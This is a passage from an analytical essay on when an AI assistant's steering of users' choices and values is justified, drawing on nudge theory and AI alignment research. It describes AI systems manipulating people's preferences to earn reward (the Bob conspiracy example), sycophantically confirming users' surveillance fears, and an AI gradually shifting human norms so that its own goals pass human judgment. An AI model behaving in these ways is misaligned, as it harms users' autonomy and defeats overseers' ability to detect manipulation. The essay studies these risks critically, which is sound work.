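A high approval rate is almost no evidence that users are exercising real control. They might approve nearly everything because the assistant is nearly always right, or because they have stopped reading. One way to find out which is to plant errors and see whether users reject them.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people about 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an AI assistant. The assistant offered sentences on request, and two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Half of the participants had watched a short video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Everyone noticed mistakes in some suggestions, but the people who had learned how the assistant worked accepted more of the flawed suggestions,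 relative to the length of their letters, and handed in letters with more errors.

Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. But the groups were small, and the one that did worse had fewer native English speakers, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the difference. The experiment is better evidence that people can know an assistant makes mistakes and still let some through.

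Testers should also count how often people reject things that were fine, because general distrust can look like careful checking, as it can with warnings about steering. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. Someone who catches every misspelling might still miss a phone plan that costs $5 a month more than an identical one.

Planted errors work only where testers know the right answer. For choices that depend on what a person wants, testers could check whether the outcome changes when users want different things. They might tell half of a group of volunteers to imagine moving to a house without broadband, and see whether more of that half than the other end up with a large data plan. This resembles the empowerment measure, except that it uses what people actually do. The testers should then repeat the experiment without the approval step. If the plans match people's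 needs just as well, the assistant was responsible for the match and the approval step had no effect on it. If they match less well, people were using the step to get what they wanted.

### Refusing the silent order and the empty question

Silent ordering seems to pass Saghai's test, since he accepts a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level as a real nudge. A user who wants plan C can scroll down and choose it. But the test applies only to someone who has a preference that could conflict with the influence, or who could work one out from what she already wants. A user with no view about phone plans can't resist a push towards B, because she has no preference that conflicts with it. Saghai says that an influence on such a person doesn't count as easily resistible, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

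Few people have a favourite phone plan, but most know roughly what they want to pay and how much data they use. If an assistant lists what each plan would have cost a customer last year, she can work out which one suits her best and ignore the order. If it lists five bundles of allowances, discounts and introductory rates, she may not know which she prefers, and she will probably go by the order. She has the same right to refuse in both cases, but only the first list makes that right easy to use.

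Empty choice passes only half of the test. Nothing pushes her towards "a low bill", so she can give whichever answer she likes without effort. But the assistant has already removed the other plans, and Saghai classes removing an option as fully controlling, along with threats and physical force. We would miss this if we looked only at how hard the assistant had pushed her.

Adding an approval step wouldn't fully fix the case. Suppose that after her answer the assistant asks, "Shall I sign you up for B?" She can now turn B down, which protects her from a plan she can see is bad, but she still can't get C. She also has less reason to say no than if the assistant had simply proposed B, because she believes it chose B based on her answer.

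## Does the user's later approval justify the steering?

Suppose that a year after signing up for plan B, the user learns about the provider's payment, or learns that her answer to the question made no difference to the outcome. She shrugs and says she's glad she has the plan. Her approval may not settle whether the steering was justified, even though nobody else seems entitled to complain on her behalf.

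On the *endorsement view*, steering is acceptable if the person it influences approves of it. Thaler and Sunstein set a similar standard in their 2008 book, writing that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The standard appeals to people who dislike officials or companies deciding what is good for others.

When the user says she is glad, she may mean that she likes plan B, or that she doesn't mind how the assistant got her to take it. People can love a house and still resent the estate agent who lied to them about the other offers. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is mainly about results. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the aim is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. By that standard, the user's approval is evidence that the steering helped. To say that her approval also gives permission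 is a stronger claim, and permission is hard to give afterwards. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and you later tell him you don't mind, you have forgiven him, but he still took it without permission.

### Which judgement counts

The standard works well for people who already know what they want. Sunstein describes Edna, a professor who has long meant to join her university's pension plan but never has. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she stays in and is glad. Ted smokes and wishes he didn't, and the gruesome pictures on a new cigarette packet make him quit. Both would have approved beforehand as well as afterwards, so it doesn't matter when we ask them.

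Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein apply the standard to many people who aren't like this. In one of their examples, a man Sugden calls Bill eats fatty food for years until he has a heart attack. Bill thought his diet was sensible, and he broke no resolution. We can say that a nudge towards salad would have made him better off as judged by himself only if we mean the judgement he would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

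Economists call these imagined wishes *latent preferences*. Sugden objects that the theory assumes Bill has a perfectly rational agent inside him, with settled wishes that psychological errors keep him from acting on. He says nobody has shown that people contain such an agent. Even people who made no errors might take whatever food was at the front of the counter, and then the cafeteria couldn't use their error-free choices to decide what to put there. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that the standard conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

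Sunstein replies that he and Thaler meant only to limit paternalism, not to avoid it. A satnav's directions are meant to be better than the driver's own judgment of the route, but the driver still picks the destination. He also thinks that cases like Ted's are common. Sugden had guessed that few people would blame their bad habits on weak self-control, and that most would say something like "all my grandparents were fat but lived to ripe old ages". Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had a self-control issue. But the question opened with the statement that many people believe they have one, and someone can admit to a weakness in general without thinking that eating cake today was an example of it.

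Sunstein concedes more when people have no settled preference. His example is Mary, whose employer puts her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with full cover, she would have liked that just as much. Since she would approve of either default, her employer can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein thinks the employer would then have to study people's welfare directly, or look at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The standard still rules out some plans, because Mary would object to a terrible one.

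Sugden (2017) defended his criticism in a rejoinder. According to a blog outline of the rejoinder, *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), he thinks whether a judgement depends on the context matters more than whether it comes before or after the nudge. If Mary prefers whatever the default gives her, we can't use her preferences to choose the default.

Sugden seems right to me about Mary, and her situation is typical when somebody has a reason to steer. A company gains little by promoting a plan that customers will hate and cancel, but it gains by choosing among plans they would accept. In the hidden sponsor case, the user might have been equally content with plan C. Her contentment with B shows that B isn't terrible, but she can still object that a payment determined which plan she got.

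### How approval becomes circular

Mary's values never changed, but steering can also change what a person cares about. Her approval then runs into a problem of circularity:

1. The endorsement view says that steering is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards.
2. She decides whether to approve by consulting her values.
3. The steering changed those values.
4. So her approval is partly a product of the steering.
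5. If the assistant had steered her the opposite way, she might have approved just as warmly.
6. So her approval can't show that this steering was better than the opposite, or better than none.

The circularity argument shows only that we need some reason besides the user's later approval to think well of the steering, not that the steering was bad. A good music teacher also changes what her pupils value, and their gratitude is partly her doing. We don't usually worry about this, because we have other reasons to think well of the teaching: the pupils hear more in the music than before and can say what they hear.

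Later disapproval is still strong evidence against the steering. If steering tends to make people approve of the result, someone who regrets it anyway does so despite that pressure, and we should take her complaint seriously. A company is therefore wrong to count satisfied users as proof and dismiss unhappy ones as noise, because the complaints are the stronger evidence.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when a person has, without meaning to, stopped wanting what she can't have. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we judged his situation only by his wishes, we would conclude that he was missing nothing. Elster suggests a partial test: if a person is free to choose otherwise, and knows it, then a lack of options can't have produced her wish. But the user in the planted wish case, whom months of jokes have made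 thrifty, passes this test because she knew she could keep plan A. The test rules out a lack of options as the source of her wish, but it doesn't detect the influence of the jokes.

Sunstein acknowledges the worry that steering can itself produce the later approval, and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother. He still thinks it "highly relevant" whether people approve of the outcome afterwards. Their approval is relevant if we care about how satisfied they are, but people can also be satisfied because they were broken, as Orwell's hero was.

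### A two-year example

Suppose the user from planted wish rates her phone plan from 0 to 10. Plan A has plenty of data, and plan B has a low bill. In the first year she cares mostly about data. The assistant can either leave her values alone or spend the year joking about people who pay for data they never use. In the second year she chooses a plan. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who is judging | Plan A | Plan B |
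|---|---|---|
| The user as she was in the first year | 8 | 5 |
| The user after a year of jokes | 4 | 9 |

If the assistant leaves her alone, she takes A, gives it an 8, and is glad that nobody talked her into B. If it tells the jokes, she takes B, gives it a 9, and is glad that she no longer wastes money on A. Either way, she would say she is happy, approve of how she came to her choice, and reject the other history.

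An assistant that aimed for the highest rating in the second year would tell the jokes, because they earn a 9 instead of an 8. The extra point may not be a gain, since the two ratings come from people who want different things. The assistant could get an even higher rating by spending the year persuading her that it doesn't matter which phone plan she has. She might then give every plan a 10, so the assistant would never need to find her a good one.

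Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this is a general problem for AI systems. Developers usually train a system as if each person's wishes were fixed. In their model, the system's actions can change those wishes, so the same person may score an action differently before and after the change. In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before he is converted, Bob would score the first exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as they come in, the total becomes positive at the third exposure, so converting him scores better than leaving him alone.

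They compare eight ways of deciding whose scores should count, including these five:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system accepts some early displeasure in order to change her, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has a free hand to change her |
| The person's at the start | The system holds her to old wishes, even if she has good reasons to change |
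| That of the person she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that |
| That of every version of her that the system could bring about | Often the only thing they would all accept is that the system does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers comes closest to judging its influence by the views people hold afterward. They call this "carte blanche" for influence and suggest it may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

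Judging the steering by what the user wanted at the start is no safer than judging it by their later approval. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant guided by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became.

The paper's most cautious proposal is to allow only influence that every reachable version of the person would prefer to no influence at all. In the phone example, it forbids the jokes, because the first-year user rates the result at 5 when she could have had an 8. It would probably allow the assistant to correct a mistake about a price, which both versions of her would welcome. But the proposal compares everything with doing nothing, which isn't an option for an assistant that has to list plans in some order.

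Carroll and colleagues also point out that all of Bob's numbers could stay the same if the system were instead introducing him to something good that he didn't yet appreciate. In that case, the influence might seem admirable. So the pattern of his approval and disapproval over time isn't enough to determine whether the influence was acceptable.

### What users approve of in practice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have these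 effects. A simpler model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some of the severe cases, Claude told people they were right to think they were under surveillance, labelled their partners toxic, or wrote every message they sent to someone they were dating.

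The researchers also examined 563,612 other conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. For all three kinds of disempowerment, the rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings alone would therefore encourage potentially disempowering conversations.

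The pattern was different when there were signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that people had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't their own scored well below average. But conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret.

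The circularity argument would predict this contrast. Someone who sends a message that doesn't sound like her can still compare it with her own sense of how she talks. But if she comes to believe in a conspiracy, she judges the conversation by the belief it strengthened, so Claude looks like the only one who told her the truth. However, the method exaggerates the contrast. The researchers often identified a misguided action by the user's regret, so those users' low ratings aren't surprising.

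The ratings have other weaknesses too. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and probably do so most often when it was unusually good or bad. The share of ratings that were thumbs up also rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations with disempowerment potential became more common. Because the researchers compared those conversations with the average for the whole period, part of the gap may only reflect when they took place. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

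The labels are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of the human ratings, but there are only four levels, so a label could be "severe" where a person would have chosen "moderate". The researchers also saw only single conversations with one company's assistant, not what happened to people afterwards. That assistant has since changed. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when advising people on relationships.

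Most of these conversations don't involve steering in the usual sense. Anthropic stresses that users asked for the verdicts and scripts, and that Claude provided them without pushing users in any direction. This makes the high ratings less sinister, but no better as evidence that the conversations did people good.

### Approval after learning the truth

A thumbs up usually comes from someone who doesn't know how the assistant influenced her. The endorsement view is more plausible if it requires *informed* approval, and Salvi and colleagues tested something close to this at the end of their e-book experiment. After people had picked a book, with or without a chatbot promoting the sponsored ones, they could keep it or take a dollar. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers then explained the whole experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and let them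 choose again.

After the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them learned about the persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. That means roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book changed their mind, while the rest still kept it.

The drop probably wasn't all a reaction to the persuasion. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and by five points among those who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels from the start, and who should have had less to learn. It fell by only 1.2 points, which could be chance, among people who had used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Perhaps people simply dislike hearing that a chatbot favoured certain books.

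This is the best evidence so far for the endorsement view. The people who kept their books knew what had happened, and they gave up a little real money to do so. But before the explanation, people had kept their books at about the same rate whether or not a chatbot had tried to persuade them. Apparently most of them, like Mary, would have been about as happy with a different book. Their approval suggests that the persuasion did them little harm, but it doesn't show that it did them any good. Nobody asked whether they approved of the persuasion itself, and someone could keep the book and still want the chatbot to stop trying to persuade them.

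Learning about an influence doesn't remove it, either. To give a fully informed verdict, a reader would have to see the other books described fairly and then choose again.

### Asking to be pushed

Approval in advance avoids much of the circularity. Suppose a woman tells her assistant on Sunday, "Make me go running on Tuesday, and don't accept excuses." On Tuesday evening it reminds her how pleased she was last time and mentions that her sister has already been for a run, so she goes. The pushing can't have produced her approval, because she gave it before the pushing began. She also chose the aim, unlike the person whose assistant made them thrifty without asking.

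Approval given afterwards can sometimes justify the steering. Sugden discusses a dinner party at which Thaler noticed his guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl away. Nobody had asked him to, but they thanked him at once. The natural reading is that they had wanted to stop even while they were eating, so they were thanking him for helping them do what they already wanted.

Advance approval is hard to rely on because people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it follows a wish she has since withdrawn, but if it orders the burger, it defeats the purpose of her first request, which she made for exactly this situation.

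The runner could have several reasons for saying no on Tuesday. She may just feel lazy, which is what she was guarding against. She may have hurt her knee, which she didn't foresee and would surely have made an exception for. Or she may have decided she hates running and would rather swim. The assistant should push only in the first case, and it may not be able to tell which case applies.

Sugden's account of weak will helps somewhat here. He describes wishes that a person endorses when calm and still acknowledges while failing to act on them. If the runner says "I know, I know, but I'm so tired", she still holds the aim she had on Sunday. But if she says she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions, she has stopped treating the missed run as a failure, and the assistant can no longer claim to be on her side against temptation. The difference isn't always so clear, and an assistant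 inclined to keep pushing could easily mistake the second answer for the first.

A request can also come at a bad moment. *Who's in Charge?* uses invented test conversations written by Claude. In one, a user has a report due and laundry to do, and he hasn't eaten by early afternoon. He can't think straight and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders him to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to him. The researchers' automated grader classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but a model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored it higher than the second.

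I'd side with the user here. He asked for an order, the matter is small, and he can ignore the order. I'd be less sure if he had asked the AI to decide whether he should leave his wife, because he would be handing over a much larger decision while he couldn't think clearly.

Advance approval also covers only what the person had in mind when she gave it. The runner agreed to reminders and perhaps to a little guilt, but not to false news about her sister or a year of remarks about her weight. A box ticked at sign-up that lets an assistant "help you reach your goals" would cover even less, since it mentions neither the goals nor the methods. And if the assistant talked her into making the request, perhaps because its owner sells running shoes, the justification is circular again, because the assistant's steering produced the approval that is supposed to justify it.

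Nobody is in a good position to judge some choices, either before or after making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they couldn't otherwise have known and also change their core preferences. Having a child is another familiar case. A woman can't know beforehand what being a parent would be like for her, and afterwards she judges it with preferences that parenthood gave her.

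Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no single answer for such choices, because people might be happy whichever option they choose. They think comparing how well the two lives would go might still settle the matter, but admit that the lives may be hard to compare. A user who is unsure about having children would probably thank an assistant that pushed her in either direction, so the assistant shouldn't treat her likely thanks as a reason to push.

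## Can the line be drawn precisely enough for a machine?

A person deciding whether to push a friend can rely on tact, but developers who don't want their AI to manipulate people need a definition they can write into a rule or teach through examples. It has to work even if the AI predicts people much better than they do. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that anyone will find a precise enough definition. He works on the safety of a possible future kind of AI that would learn roughly as human brains do, and he looked for a definition to use in it.

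Suppose a smoker with no wish to stop asks a health assistant how long smokers live. It tells him truthfully that lifelong smokers die about ten years earlier, on average, than people who never smoked. After thinking about this for a week, he wants to quit. Now suppose instead that he was already thinking of quitting, and a tobacco company has paid to influence the assistant. The assistant tells him, also truthfully, about a woman who smoked all her life and lived to 100, and he decides to carry on. Most people would call the statistic good advice and the anecdote manipulation, although both are true and both changed what he wants. A definition should at least separate these two cases.

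### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts with how people picture the will. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth, though not exactly how her hand will move. He thinks we explain this by crediting her with a "wanting" that starts in her and has no earlier cause. We picture ourselves the same way. When we notice a cause of our wanting, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases, the action feels a little less like our own.

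From there, the argument goes as follows:

1. People call influence manipulation when they trace an action back and arrive at somebody else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, they treat the press as Bob's doing.
2. This assumes that the trail stops at a will that nothing caused.
3. No will is like that. What people want depends on their biology and their circumstances, including what others have said to them.
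4. A system that models people accurately will find those causes, so in its model the trail never stops at anybody.
5. A rule against manipulation that relies on the mistaken picture may therefore not constrain what the system plans.

Suppose the assistant can predict that the smoker will quit if he hears the statistic and keep smoking if he hears the anecdote. Whether it mentions one of them or says nothing, it has in effect chosen the result. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where it makes no sense to talk of letting the rocks decide for themselves.

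He adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" differ partly in whether the speaker likes the influence. People who get good at changing minds mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. He fears that an AI with its own goal would do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards that goal while classifying each step as helpful counsel.

One commenter on the post objected that we can describe manipulation without mentioning free will. In the commenter's description, one party says false or partly true things that predictably give another party wrong beliefs, and the other then acts on those beliefs in a way that suits the first. Byrnes replied that he meant his account of free will to make readers take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no precise definition, not to settle the matter. We can be sure that socks exist even if we can't define one, but he thinks we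 can't be as sure about manipulation. Most of his case therefore depends on whether the proposed definitions fail.

### Comparing the smoker with other versions of himself

We could define manipulation by comparing a person's values with those he would have had if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes reports that Max Harms suggested in 2024 penalising an AI for any difference between the two. This *no-action baseline* would discourage brainwashing without requiring anyone to decide which values are good. Harms offered it only as a stopgap, because it would also discourage an AI from talking to people about the history of philosophy, which might change their values in ways they would welcome.

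Byrnes thought the stopgap was worse than Harms had admitted, since even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that the rule covers only what people want for its own sake, not their plans for getting it. Under this rule, the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it may not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

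On Harms's reading, the assistant may give the statistic if the smoker already wanted a long life and didn't know how much smoking could shorten it. But if he had never cared much what happened to him after 70 and started caring because of the statistic, giving it counts against the assistant under the rule. The smoker himself might not be able to say which happened, and the assistant would have to know before it spoke.

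It is also hard to say what "without the AI" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that people change anyway, and that the absence of a recommendation system could mean a random list, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Without his assistant, the smoker might have asked a doctor, or he might have seen a cigarette advertisement that made him keener to smoke. In the second case, the rule would require the assistant to leave him as keen as the advertisement would have made him.

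Byrnes also considers comparing the smoker with an idealised version of himself who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI counsels him if it moves him towards that version's conclusions, and manipulates him if it moves him away from them. This separates the statistic from the anecdote if the idealised smoker would want to quit, but nobody knows what he would want. Byrnes asks whether someone with infinite time would go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. Under this rule, the AI's methods also don't matter. If the idealised smoker would quit, scaring the real one with a forged X-ray counts as counsel because it moves him towards quitting.

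Another commenter describes, with low confidence, a more elaborate proposal from the Alignment Research Center. The AI would take an action only if the person's possible future selves would approve on the whole, including the selves who would result from the other actions it could have taken. An advertisement that won over everyone who saw it would still fail, because most of those selves would never have seen it and could get an honest account of its effects. The statistic would probably pass, since even a version of the smoker who never heard it might wish he had. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each self. If one powerful experience would make him fonder of cigarettes and nothing would have the opposite effect, the result depends on how many of the imagined selves have had that experience.

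### Restricting what the AI aims at

A rule could instead restrict what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI would give the smoker relevant information without trying to influence what he ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well. The health assistant follows this rule if it gives the statistic because he asked, while the tobacco company's assistant breaks it.

Byrnes objects that a good explainer can't be so indifferent. Suppose the smoker answers that his grandfather smoked and lived to 90. An assistant that doesn't care what he believes will leave it there. A good teacher would notice the mistake and try to find a better way to explain averages, knowing that he would probably want to quit if she succeeded. Byrnes thinks the most important job of advanced AI will be to work out surprising truths and explain them to us, so we need it to behave like the teacher. He thinks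 beliefs and desires are too entangled for an AI to work on one without affecting the other.

A commenter suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, but not for them to reach any particular conclusion. Once the smoker understands why his grandfather's example proves little, the assistant stops, even if he lights another cigarette. This seems to answer most of Byrnes's objection, but an assistant could still treat the cigarette as a sign that he hasn't understood.

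In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) build a similar restriction into training. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to harm on purpose and its ideal state is hard to specify, and they give people's preferences as an example. Their system still tries to get a high score, but it calculates each action's score as if the action had no effect on the delicate part.

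In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is blocking the short way. An ordinary system pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues' system scores every plan as if the person stayed put, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

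We can apply this to a news app that earns a point whenever the smoker clicks on a story. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Football story | Story about the old smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he clicks today | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that he clicks tomorrow, after today's story has affected his tastes | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that he clicks tomorrow if his tastes stay the same | 60% | 60% |
| Expected points in ordinary training | 1.2 | 1.3 |
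| Expected points with his tastes treated as delicate | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training leads the app to show the user the story about the old smoker, because it makes him fonder of smoking and easier to please tomorrow. The new method removes that advantage, so the app shows him football. But if he had a 70% chance of clicking on the smoking story today, that story would earn 1.3 points even under the new method. The app would then show it, and his tastes would change even though the app had no incentive to change them.

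Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning unlikely to come to harm by accident. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but not if you fumble. In their simulation of a recommendation system, users' preferences drifted less with the method than without it. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

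The method can also block good advice. Suppose designers reward the health assistant for improving the smoker's health and treat what he wants as delicate. If the statistic can improve his health only by making him want to quit, the assistant has no incentive to mention it. If the designers treat only his deepest values as delicate, and not his plans, the assistant may have an incentive to mention it. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. Here that choice determines whether the assistant has a reason to advise him, so the designers must draw much of the line themselves before they can use the method.

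### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They examine four features that a definition might include, and find problems with each:

| Feature | What it means | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person would earn the system more reward in training | A system may never act on its incentive, and one without an incentive could manipulate someone by chance |
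| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to detect this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him | It isn't clear what he has to know: that the system is operating, how it decides or how its developers trained it |
| Harm | For example, he would have been better off without the influence | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

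Requiring all four features works for the clear cases. The tobacco company's assistant has an incentive, conceals it, and will choose whatever keeps the smoker smoking, which leaves him worse off. The health assistant may also have an incentive, if its developers reward it when users quit, and it may plan what to say. But if the smoker knows this and benefits, the influence is neither covert nor harmful.

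Cases in between are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which tell people nothing new but don't clearly manipulate them. Open guilt trips, like the father's at Christmas, are also hard to classify. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats them as an exception to its view that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) excludes them because it counts only covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that a person notices but doesn't accept as coercion, which seems too strong a word for a guilt trip.

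A definition of manipulation that leaves out harm or intent covers too much. Some researchers have proposed avoiding arguments about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, even though it has to influence students to be useful. If the definition left out intent, a system would count as manipulative because of something it did once while trying actions at random.

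Intent may be easier to test than the lack of agreement suggests. One approach they review, which resembles the test for silent ordering, is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. For the tobacco company's assistant, this would mean checking whether it finds another anecdote that works if the first one stops keeping people smoking.

### Do minds already contain a solution?

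A commenter whom others call John argues that a precise notion of non-manipulation must exist, though nobody has found it. He reasons that a general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and passing each to another copy of its problem-solver. One copy could sometimes reach its own goal more easily by overwriting another's goal, but if copies did this all the time, the system would never solve anything complicated. Any very capable AI must therefore have some way to stop its copies from manipulating each other, and perhaps the same method would work between an AI and a person. John admits that we can't tell from this argument what the method is.

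Byrnes answers with an example. Someone who wants to look nice tonight has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. The person doesn't give up on looking nice just to get the sweater dry. Byrnes thinks this is because no separate part of the person's mind is in charge of drying; they think about the dryer with the evening at the back of their mind. For AI, the example suggests only that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes at the back of its mind, which Byrnes says many people already treat as the default plan. John replies that people do get absorbed in a small goal and forget the larger one. Byrnes agrees, but says they usually notice later and learn from the mistake.

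Even if John is right about minds, the solution may not work for two parties. Drying the sweater and looking nice both serve one person's aims, so it is clear when the drying has gone wrong. The smoker and his assistant have no shared goal that determines whether he should go on wanting to smoke. Byrnes sees a similar problem with the hope that an AI could learn what manipulation is by protecting itself from it. An AI that wants only paperclips will resist any change to that goal, because a change would mean fewer paperclips. People are still working out what they want, so they need to stay open to some changes in their goals.

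Other commenters suggest which changes those might be. One expects that a reasoner who discovered that some odd string of words could control it would remove that weakness, but would choose to stay open to evidence and argument. The smoker might want to keep responding to statistics and stop being swayed by stories about one old woman. Another points out that many people avoid heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that change in themselves legitimate. These suggestions seem promising, but the commenter who mentioned heroin expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values.

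### Leaving the line to human judgment

We may not need a definition if people can recognise manipulation when they see it. One commenter accepts that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, but says people can still tell them apart. They could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. If the assistant said, "I keep mentioning your daughter because that seems to affect you," the smoker could tell it to stop. Developers could also train an AI on many people's judgments of which influences are acceptable.

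Byrnes expects this to look like the obvious solution to people who work on language models. He worries that the standard can change. An AI with the goals of making people feel pleasure and respecting their norms might gradually change those norms until people accepted being drugged into permanent bliss. At each step, it would be following human judgment at the time.

Another commenter makes the same point with an AI that likes pink ponies and looks for the plan that leads to the most ponies without the person ever calling it manipulation. Someone who saw the whole plan beforehand would call it manipulation, but someone living through it wouldn't. The commenter who trusted human judgment replies that if an honest AI persuades you to want ponies, then a future with ponies is one you like. This repeats the endorsement view and is circular in the same way, because the AI helped make you like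 that future.

Developers could reduce this drift by also asking people who haven't talked to the AI, or by comparing today's judgments with older ones. Unaffected people would be harder to find as more people used the same system, and older judgments would sometimes be wrong. But these checks would at least show that the standard was changing.

Byrnes raises a further objection to his own argument. People are often reliably helpful to each other, even though they share the mistaken picture of the will. He thinks an early AI might pick up the same picture and stay helpful long enough to get us through the most dangerous period, but he doubts that this would last. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, yet if he were planning a moon mission, he would ignore that illusion and use physics. He expects a capable AI to plan the same way, using its accurate model of people and ignoring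 the intuitive one that contains the idea of manipulation.

### A vague line, no line, or one we can't teach

This debate involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that the line between advice and manipulation is vague, that there is no line, and that we can't convey that line to a very capable AI.

The arguments strongly suggest that the line is vague. The proposed definitions don't work well for ordinary cases, and even people find the graphic pictures of smoking hard to classify. But many useful distinctions are vague. For example, doctors can use the term "heavy smoker" even though no exact number of cigarettes a day defines it.

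The arguments don't show that there is no line between advice and manipulation. People who thought the sun went round the Earth were wrong about why night falls, but they were right that night differs from day. We could likewise be wrong about why manipulation differs from advice and still be right that it does. The statistic describes what usually happens to smokers, whereas the anecdote describes a rare exception, which the paid assistant chose in order to sell cigarettes. These differences don't depend on the smoker having an uncaused will, and a system that knew every cause of his decision could also detect them, probably better than he could.

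Byrnes notes that temperature is a useful concept even though an all-knowing observer would track every particle instead. He doubts that treating agency the same way would separate counsel from manipulation, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them cleverly and so count as an agent. That is a good objection to one definition. Several failed definitions suggest that a precise one is hard to find, but not that there is nothing to define. Byrnes himself guesses only that manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none that would help make AI safe.

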